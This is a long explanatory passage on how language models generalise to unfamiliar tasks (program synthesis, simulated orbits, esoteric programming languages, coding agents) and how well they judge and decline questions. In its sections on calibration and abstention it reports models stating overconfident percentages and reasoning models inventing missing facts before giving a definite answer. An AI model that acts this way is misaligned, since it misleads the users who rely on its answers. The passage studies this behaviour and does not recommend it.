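The variety of the training problems is a more likely cause. Three-step problems with five operations allow 125 different sequences, so a model gains little by memorising which operation follows which, whereas Zhao and colleagues gave their models only three pairs. They also fine-tuned for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples, and this much practice on a few patterns may have made the models rigid. A direct test would keep the model and the amount of training fixed and vary only the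 number of combinations.

One of Zhao and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. The models quickly learned an unfamiliar pair of operations once about 0.015% of the further training data contained it. Zhao and colleagues call such training a patch, but if so few examples are enough, the models may already have been able to perform the operations and only needed examples of them occurring together.

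### How does distance from the training data affect programming?

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured novelty on a continuous scale rather than in the few separate categories used in the letter puzzles. They listed about 7 million short arithmetic programs, built from a variable x, the four basic operations and functions such as sine and square root. A model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced all of them.

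Two programs can differ in structure or in behaviour. For example, x × (x + x) and x × x + x × x have different structures but always give the same result. Voigt and colleagues turned each program into two lists of 32 numbers, one summarising its structure and the other the shape of its graph. The distance between two programs' structure lists shows how much their structures differ, and the distance between their graph lists shows how much their graphs differ in shape.

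They then trained models on programs from the 80% nearest the centre of each space, and tested them on either unseen programs from the same region or programs from the outer 20%. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of ten attempts (pass@10).

| What was new in the outer region | Measure | Inner region | Outer region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | pass@1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
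| Behaviour | pass@10 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Structure | pass@1 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Structure | pass@10 | 41.6 | 30.5 |

The models did no worse when they had to use familiar constructions to produce unfamiliar graphs, but their first-attempt successes fell by almost a third when they had to write unfamiliar constructions. That drop is still much smaller than the collapse in the letter puzzles.

Some of the loss may be due to difficulty more than distance, because programs far from the centre can be longer or more complicated. Training a model on outer programs would show how hard they are when familiar, but Voigt and colleagues do not report that comparison.

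A separate experiment also suggests that varied training is important. A model trained on programs chosen for varied behaviour solved 30.5% of problems from a similar sample, but only about 10% from two other samples. A model trained on programs that varied in both structure and behaviour solved about 19% of the problems in each of the three samples.

Larger models did better, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power, and the gap for new structures did not close. However, the models had only two to eight layers and wrote their programs without a chain of thought.

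### Can a model predict orbits without discovering gravity?

A model can also predict well without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation.

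Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the planet and its sun. If the model had learned something like that law, a few examples of forces should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law behind the predictions in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same program found Newton's law when it was run on the predictions of a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

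*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never formed an accurate map of space, so it could not calculate distances reliably.

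Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise to them to make the model robust to its own errors. They also varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, its internal state contained an almost exact description of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's account of planetary motion. With only two, it contained an almost exact value for the force.

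Newton's laws explain the second result. For short time steps, the next position is approximately:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Here **r** is the position, Δt is the time between observations and **a** is the acceleration, which gravity determines. A model given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration. A model given the last 100 can fit an ellipse instead, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave more accurate predictions. Training for accuracy alone therefore did not favour Newton's explanation.

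The researchers had to know Newton's answer to choose the restriction that produced it. Liu and colleagues also only showed that they could read the force from the model's internal state. They did not repeat the test of applying it to new tasks. Their work shows that this kind of model can represent the force, but not that it would discover an unknown law unaided.

### Does reinforcement learning add new skills?

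These experiments mostly trained models to reproduce text or data. Reasoning models also learn by reinforcement, which rewards their successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only makes models use existing ones more reliably.

They test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt:

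$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose it faces two such problems, and training raises its chance to 80% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 1% to 40%, while its average chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 92% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to someone who asks once, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

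*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that models trained with the reinforcement learning methods of the time gained no abilities beyond those of the models they started from. It suggests that the methods may have explored too little, or lacked the repeated interaction with an environment that could produce new experience.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard methods often have this limit but argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can take a model past it. With standard methods, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, but it could first learn the missing skills from easier problems. The paper counts an ability as new if the model can solve a previously unsolved problem with the same large number of attempts.

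That is a reasonable practical test, but its result depends on the number of attempts. A problem that the original model solves once in a million tries looks unsolvable after 256.

The two positions are also less opposed than they seem, because a model can combine steps it already knows into a solution that is, for practical purposes, new. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time.

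### What can small models show about frontier systems?

Controlled experiments are good at refuting general assumptions. The orbit model shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the underlying law, and the letter puzzles show that correct written steps can still be followed by a wrong answer. A larger model might avoid both failures, but its developers would need more than high accuracy on familiar problems to show that it does.

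These experiments are much weaker evidence of what the largest models cannot do. Zhao and colleagues trained models of very different sizes on the same narrow puzzles and found the same failures, which shows that more parameters don't make up for narrow data. Frontier models have more parameters but also far more varied data, which helped in both the symbol puzzles and the programming tests. Many are also trained with reinforcement learning and can use tools, and none of these experiments with letters, symbols or programs included either.

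The 30% loss on structurally new programs can't be converted into an expected loss for a commercial model on a particular task. The figure is meaningful because Voigt and colleagues could measure the distance from every test program to the training data, and nobody outside the company can make that measurement for a commercial model.

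## What happens when frontier models meet altered or unfamiliar versions of tasks they can do?

Even when a model's training data is secret, researchers can take a task the model does well and change its numbers, rules, size or answer language while keeping the underlying problem the same. A lower score on the altered version suggests that the model depended on familiar material, provided the change did not also make the task harder. Most disagreements about these tests are about whether it did.

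### Early tests with new rules and new numbers

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave models "counterfactual" tasks, which apply a familiar procedure under an unusual rule. One was addition in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 15 + 26 makes 42. GPT-4 was much less accurate in base nine than in base ten.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the problems included an added statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

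Other tests from the same period found smaller effects. Zhang and colleagues (2024, cited in Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench*, 2026) wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions. All these results come from models of 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how much a current model would lose.

### Was the collapse in "The Illusion of Thinking" real?

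The best-known test of this kind, reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), changed the size of puzzles but kept their rules. The researchers began with the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models did worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants did better in 2025, so the older questions may have been in the training data. To avoid that problem, the researchers turned to four puzzles that they could make larger step by step.

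In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a program checked the list.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model scored zero on large ones. Near the puzzle size at which their scores fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had most of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models do not develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

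In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. The decisive objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models received zero for failing to solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises these unsolvable puzzles.

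Lawsen's other main objection is that long solutions do not fit within the output limit. The table, which uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, shows why this cannot explain the Tower of Hanoi results. The last column shows how often a model would produce a perfect list of moves if it got each move right 99% of the time, a rate assumed for illustration.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
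|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 0 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the list of moves exceeds 64,000 tokens only at 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes illegal moves and repeated positions among the failures beyond about eight disks, and stopping early to save space would not cause those errors.

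The last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the model makes errors at a small, constant rate per move. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so this rate is enough to reduce good scores to almost zero within a few disks, even if the model understands the method equally well at every size. This would not explain the shorter chains of thought, which remain the most puzzling finding.

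Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method for a puzzle far larger than any they could solve by writing out every move. The result is weak evidence that they worked the method out themselves, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

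The River Crossing results for six or more pairs should therefore be discarded. The Tower of Hanoi results are valid as a measure of how several 2025 models performed when they had to write hundreds of moves without tools. They do not show a general limit on reasoning, or whether newer models would fail on puzzles of the same size.

### The same problems in five strange languages

EsoLang-Bench, which Sharma and Chopra introduced in March 2026, changes the programming language in which models must answer. It has 80 short problems, such as adding two integers, sorting numbers and checking whether brackets match. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting ("xhigh") and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in Python, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79.

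The models then had to solve the same problems in five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors designed as jokes or challenges. Befunge-98 programs are two-dimensional grids, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions.

Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of cells and change the numbers in them. The program `,>,[<+>-]<.` reads two characters into neighbouring cells, adds the second character's code to the first's and prints the character with the resulting code. Given "5 7", it adds the codes for 5 (53) and the space (32), and prints character 85, the letter U. To add typed numbers correctly, a program has to turn characters into numbers, handle minus signs and several digits, and turn the answer back into characters.

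Sharma and Chopra gave the models full documentation for the language and tried five ways of prompting. In the simplest, the model wrote one program. In another, it also saw three solved examples. In the other three, it could correct its program over up to five rounds, using results from the language's interpreter (the software that runs the program). The models had no tools of their own.

The best score in any language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 xhigh on Befunge-98 with interpreter results. No model solved anything beyond the easiest 20 problems. The solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Examples helped much more in a 2025 experiment by Michael Wang and colleagues, which Sharma and Chopra cite. They raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

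### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to scarce training data. GitHub, the largest public store of code, has 684,596 projects labelled as Python but only 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. They argue that difficulty alone is an unlikely cause, because LLM-based systems have solved olympiad problems and improved on known algorithms. They also cite *ConvexBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if a formula describes a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. As the formulas went from two nested layers to 100, frontier models' scores fell from about 1.0 to 0.2. Their scores on EsoLang-Bench were zero on all but the easiest problems.

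This argument is not convincing, because Brainfuck and olympiad mathematics are hard for different reasons. A Brainfuck programmer has to keep track of hundreds or thousands of tiny steps without named variables, and one mistake breaks the program. One benchmark author wrote correct solutions to most of the problems, which shows that they can be solved, but no group of human programmers took the test.

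The scarcity explanation also fits the order of the scores badly. Models did best in Befunge-98 and could not use Whitespace at all, although Befunge-98 has fewer GitHub projects (86 against 125). Many Whitespace answers failed because the models added visible text, such as a heading or code-block markers, even when the prompt forbade it.

The three solved examples for Whitespace were among the 80 problems, so a model could have scored 3.75% by copying them exactly. Every model scored zero. This suggests that producing a long string of invisible characters was difficult in itself, regardless of programming skill.

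Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving their explanation would require an invented language, with its complexity held constant and the amount of training data varied. There is also some reason to want an independent replication, because they present the small adding program above as part of a real run, but the program does not produce the outputs they report.

### What changed when the models had tools?

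Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, repeated the test in June with coding agents, which are LLMs in a harness that lets them edit files and run programs. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked as follows:

1. It read a problem and wrote a program, with a short guide to the language available.
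2. It ran the program on its own test inputs as often as it liked.
3. It submitted the program and learned only how many of six hidden tests had passed. It had three submissions per problem, and had to pass all six tests with one of them.
4. It went on to the next problem, keeping any files it had made.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
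|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 xhigh's best result in Brainfuck without tools had been 6.2%. The scores of 0–11% are therefore not the limit of what that model can do, just as the low ARC-AGI-3 scores partly reflected the harness.

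Tools did not help every model. The six agents score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python software, but their scores on the esoteric languages span 88 points. The bottom row's score, listed under Kimi K2.5, may belong to a different model, because the list of model identifiers gives "kimi-k2-thinking" for Kimi K2.5.

The results were stable. Scores for each agent and language differed by at most two problems across three separate sessions, and running the two strongest agents in another harness changed their scores by at most two problems.

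### How the strongest agents wrote Brainfuck

GPT-5.4 xhigh and Opus 4.6 often avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. They wrote Python programs that produced Brainfuck, a technique known as metaprogramming. Here is a much simplified example:

```python
def move(a, b):    # the pointer is at cell a, and b is further right
    d = b - a
    return "[-" + ">" * d + "+" + "<" * d + "]"
```

Calling `move(0, 3)` returns `[->>>+<<<]`, which moves the number in cell 0 to cell 3. Once this function works, the agent can refer to cells by number instead of counting arrows. It can build larger functions from smaller ones, such as one that adds two digits and carries, and reuse them in later problems.

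Opus 4.6 made the change early in the series, on the problem of adding two integers. Its first, 1,884-character program failed. It then used a Python generator that stored each decimal digit in its own cell, and the resulting 24,500-character program passed all six tests. The prompt had not suggested this technique.

To find out how much using a generator mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. They also tried other languages for the generator. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

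| Method | GPT-5.4 xhigh | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Python generator allowed | 79 | 64 |
| JavaScript generator | 77 | 63 |
| Rust generator | 79 | 55 |
| Brainfuck written directly | 29 | 27 |

The choice of generator language made little difference to GPT-5.4 xhigh, so the advantage comes from working in a familiar language, not from Python in particular. But the drop to 29 and 27 may overstate the effect of metaprogramming. To enforce the rule, Sharma and colleagues also removed command-line access, which the agents could have used for other things, such as running many tests at once.

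Even so, 29 problems is far more than the five that GPT-5.4 xhigh solved in the original benchmark. Part of the improvement came from other features of the agent set-up, such as more chances to test a program and the ability to keep notes and files. The two projects also used different guides to the languages. For example, the agents' guide to Shakespeare warned that the line "You are 72" is invalid, while a sample solution in EsoLang-Bench includes it.

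### Can weaker agents borrow the strategy?

Sharma and colleagues next tested whether the weaker agents lacked the idea or the ability to carry it out. They gave three of the agents written advice, drawn from Opus 4.6's work, to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them, and repair the generator instead of its output. In a second condition, the agents also received working Python functions for generating Brainfuck, but no solutions to the problems.

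With advice alone, Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 8. With the functions, Sonnet solved 64, the same as Opus, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, but Haiku 4.5 solved only 7.

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could therefore use the functions but not write them. The functions gave the two models more than a general strategy, though, because they came mostly from Opus's work on these same problems and already handled multi-digit arithmetic and printing, which are among the hardest parts of many of the tasks.

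Extra test runs did not help a model that lacked a working strategy. When the researchers raised the limit on test runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus improved steadily, but Haiku stayed near zero.

### Does turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one count as generalisation?

One could say that the agents never learned to program in Brainfuck. They solved the problems in Python, where they were already close to perfect, and used a translator to convert the solutions. When they had to write Brainfuck directly, they failed at almost two thirds of the problems they could solve in Python. On this view, good tools let the agents apply a familiar skill more widely without making the skill itself more general.

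But the agents had to write the translator themselves. To do that, they had to understand exactly what each Brainfuck command does, find out where their understanding was wrong and design a way to store numbers that the language does not provide. Human programmers also rely on translators. Almost none of them write the machine code that a processor runs, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot adapt to a new processor.

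The agents also did not succeed only by translating. In Shakespeare, the strongest agents could write programs directly, and metaprogramming was not their main strategy. Testing and correcting programs was apparently enough to take GPT-5.4 xhigh from 2.5% to 100%, even though Shakespeare has the fewest public examples of any of the languages.

The agents therefore did generalise, if generalising means succeeding at an unfamiliar kind of task by reorganising what one already knows. But the model and tools succeeded together, and the scores are weak evidence of what the model can do when it has to answer immediately.

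It is less certain how unfamiliar the task was. Sharma and colleagues call the languages only rare, and explicitly do not claim that they were absent from the training data. For many years, hobbyists have also been writing programs that generate Brainfuck, so the models may already have been familiar with the strategy.

The method also depends on conditions that many unfamiliar tasks do not meet. Each language had complete, exact rules and an interpreter that immediately showed what a program did. A company's private programming language may have both, and Sharma and colleagues had such languages in mind. A doctor facing an unknown disease has neither a full set of rules nor a way to test many guesses quickly.

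Neither project tested GPT-6 Astra or any other model released since the summer, and their results on programming do not show how current models would handle altered problems in mathematics or science. Sharma and Chopra plan to add at least 40 unpublished problems in November 2026, and possibly another language. New problems will help prevent models from relying on memorised answers, but they will not show whether a model fails because a problem is unfamiliar or because it is difficult.

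## Do models know when their answers are right, and do they decline when they should?

The coding agents in the esoteric-language tests could run a program to see whether it worked. Someone who asks a model for a date or a drug dose must often decide from the reply alone whether to trust it. That is much easier if the model is more confident when its answer is more likely to be right, and if it declines questions it cannot answer.

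The common complaint that models "don't know what they don't know" can mean three things:

- Models are overconfident, so the answers they give at 90% confidence are right less than 90% of the time.
- Models cannot rank their answers, so their confidence is no higher when they are right than when they are wrong.
- Models do not act on their uncertainty, so they give a definite answer even when their own reasoning contains doubts.

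Each of these can be true without the others. Model C in the earlier calibration example was badly overconfident but ranked its answers perfectly by how likely they were to be right. A model with excellent confidence figures might still answer every question. The evidence for overconfidence is strong, but many models can rank their answers to some extent. Whether they decline when their confidence is low depends heavily on how they are asked.

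### How can we read a model's confidence?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets these replies:

| Reply | Times |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 |
| "It's Canberra" | 3 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 2 |
| "Sydney" | 2 |

Suppose also that these shares match the model's internal probabilities. The token probabilities then give the exact reply "Canberra" only 30%, because the model divides its probability among several ways of saying the same thing. Agreement between the samples gives 80%, since eight of the ten replies name Canberra. If the user asks how sure the model is, it may write "95%". That percentage is generated text and need not match either of the other figures.

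To measure agreement properly, one has to group replies by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's 2023 paper on semantic uncertainty, cited in *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024), introduced a measure of this kind called semantic entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

Here p(c) is the total probability of the replies with meaning c. If two meanings have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. Treating the four wordings as four answers would give 1.97 bits, which makes the model look far less certain than it is.

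Repeated sampling can only reveal unstable answers. If the model wrongly replied "Sydney" every time, agreement would be 100% and semantic entropy zero. In reasoning models, high token probabilities in the final reply are also weak evidence that the reasoning was sound, because the reply mostly repeats an answer already reached in the chain of thought.

### What did "mostly know what they know" mean?

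The best-known early result, from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), is more limited than the title suggests. The researchers tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. Because each option is a single token, different wordings of the same answer are not a problem. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and their calibration improved when the prompt included a few worked examples.

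When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell considerably. The largest model chose that option too rarely, and even 20 worked examples did not help. GPT-4 similarly failed to choose "neither" in the syllogism experiment. Comparing listed options seems easier for models than judging whether any of them is right.

Kadavath and colleagues also asked models whether their own answers were true or false, and took the probability a model gave to "true" as its confidence. Without worked examples, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. Showing the model several of its other attempts also helped, though less for programs and long mathematical solutions than for short answers.

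They also trained the largest model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The table compares training on trivia only with training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, all four | Brier, all four |
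|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

A model trained only on trivia was very good at separating the arithmetic questions it could answer from those it could not, but its estimates of its chance of being right were far off. On story completion, it predicted a low chance of success on almost every question, and its Brier score was worse than if it had always predicted 50%. Its ability to rank questions carried over to new subjects better than its calibration did, but neither carried over reliably.

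A model could predict which of its answers are right by learning which questions are hard for everyone, even if it had no self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different texts. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which suggests a small amount of self-knowledge.

"Mostly know" meant that a model's probabilities were informative when researchers used a suitable format and gave the model examples. The result does not show that a chatbot's "I'm 90% sure" is reliable.

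### How well calibrated are current models?

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from academic experts, is the main source of calibration figures for recent models. The model gives an answer and its confidence as a percentage, and another LLM checks the answer against the key. When the exam appeared in 2025, calibration errors were above 80 points and accuracy was below 10%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors.

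The exam uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

This figure is always at least as large as the gap between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy, so adding it to the accuracy gives the highest average confidence the model could have had. The encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from February 2026, shown here with that maximum added. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

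| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |

The stronger models have much lower calibration errors than the weak ones, but the ceiling on their stated confidence is about as high. If a model always states 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 5% to 55%, its calibration error falls from 90 points to 40 without the model becoming any more cautious. Most of the improvement in calibration error since 2025 could have happened this way.

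The top models in autumn 2026 differ widely in calibration. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the most accurate model scores 54.8% with a calibration error of 39, so its average confidence could be as high as 94%. The runner-up scores 46.5% with an error of 20, so its average confidence is at most about 67%. Much better calibration is therefore possible on very hard questions, even for a model near the top of the table. Scale Labs gives no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scores 46.1%.

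The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use, because its makers accepted only questions that several leading LLMs had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 10,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 1,000 of them wrong. It would score zero with 90% confidence on an exam made up of those 1,000 questions. The effect is weaker for models released after the questions were chosen, but they may make many of the same mistakes as the older ones.

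Errors in the answer key can also cause a model that is confident and right to be marked wrong. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding. The team has since been correcting the questions in a separate version called HLE-Rolling.

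A model could also have a low calibration error on this exam and still be unable to rank its answers, like model B in the earlier example.

### What does a hallucination rate measure?

Tests of factual knowledge often report a "hallucination rate" instead of calibration. A hallucination here is a wrong answer given as if it were right. The rate depends on which questions it counts. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

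| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 30 | 35 |
| Declined | 10 | 35 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 33% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 50% |

The last row shows how often the model gives a false answer when it does not give the right one. E does better on this measure because it declines half of the questions it cannot answer correctly. But someone who uses E will see more false answers than someone who uses D, and half as many right ones. The share of all questions that a model answers falsely is a better guide to how often it will mislead its users than the last row, which is a better measure of its restraint.

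### Are people better at judging their own answers?

People are often overconfident too, so an overconfident model is not necessarily a worse judge of its own answers than a person is. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, summarise work by Cash and colleagues, who asked people and LLMs how confident they were on trivia questions and on questions about hand-drawn pictures, both before and after answering. The LLMs' estimates were usually about as accurate as people's, or better.

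Xu and colleagues compared LLMs with earlier results from psychology and found that task difficulty affected the models' calibration less than it affected people's. Both research groups found that many LLMs were more overconfident after answering than before, so answering seems to make a model's estimate of its own accuracy worse.

These results cover fairly short questions. They do not show how experts would compare with models on Humanity's Last Exam, where specialists may find it easier than models to recognise questions outside their field.

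### Do models decline questions that have no answer?

A model can be well calibrated on questions with answers and still fail to notice that a question has none. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this with 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They divided the reasons for abstaining into six kinds:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question contains a false premise, such as "Who was the first woman to walk on the Moon?"
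- The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The context lacks a necessary fact.
- It is unclear what the user wants.

In one of their examples of a missing fact, a dog owner has been told to give 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not stated, so a good reply would ask for it.

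For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took existing problems and deleted everything before the final question. For example, "Anna has five apples and buys three more. How many apples does she have?" would become "How many apples does she have?" They counted a reply as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, pointed out what was missing or expressed uncertainty, even if it also gave part of an answer. The main score is recall, which measures how often the model abstained when it should have.

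Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human graders 88% of the time, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

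Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall, the share of questions a model declined out of those it should have declined, was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. They were also worse at abstaining on mathematics and science questions, the kind they were trained to solve. They often invented information missing from the question and then gave a definite answer.

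When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

The pairs make this a good test of those two training procedures, but not of reasoning models in general. Both reasoning models are modified versions of open models, and the main comparison cut off their reasoning after 4,000 tokens, which may have made them answer some questions too early. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure should not be applied to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

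### Can models tell an ambiguous question from a gap in their knowledge?

Declining is more useful if the model also gives the right reason. If the question is incomplete, the user can supply what is missing. If the model lacks the knowledge, it could search the web or pass the question to someone else. In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could tell these cases apart. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions, and for each one the model must do one of three things:

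1. Answer the question.
2. Report that the question is ambiguous or incomplete, which Ren and colleagues call data uncertainty.
3. Report that the question has an answer but is beyond the model's ability, which they call model uncertainty.

The questions that do have answers are hard to solve without tools. They include olympiad mathematics and factual questions that would normally need a web search. A question counts as beyond a model's ability only if that model fails to answer it correctly.

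The score for each kind of uncertainty is an F1 score, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of the model's reports of that kind that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

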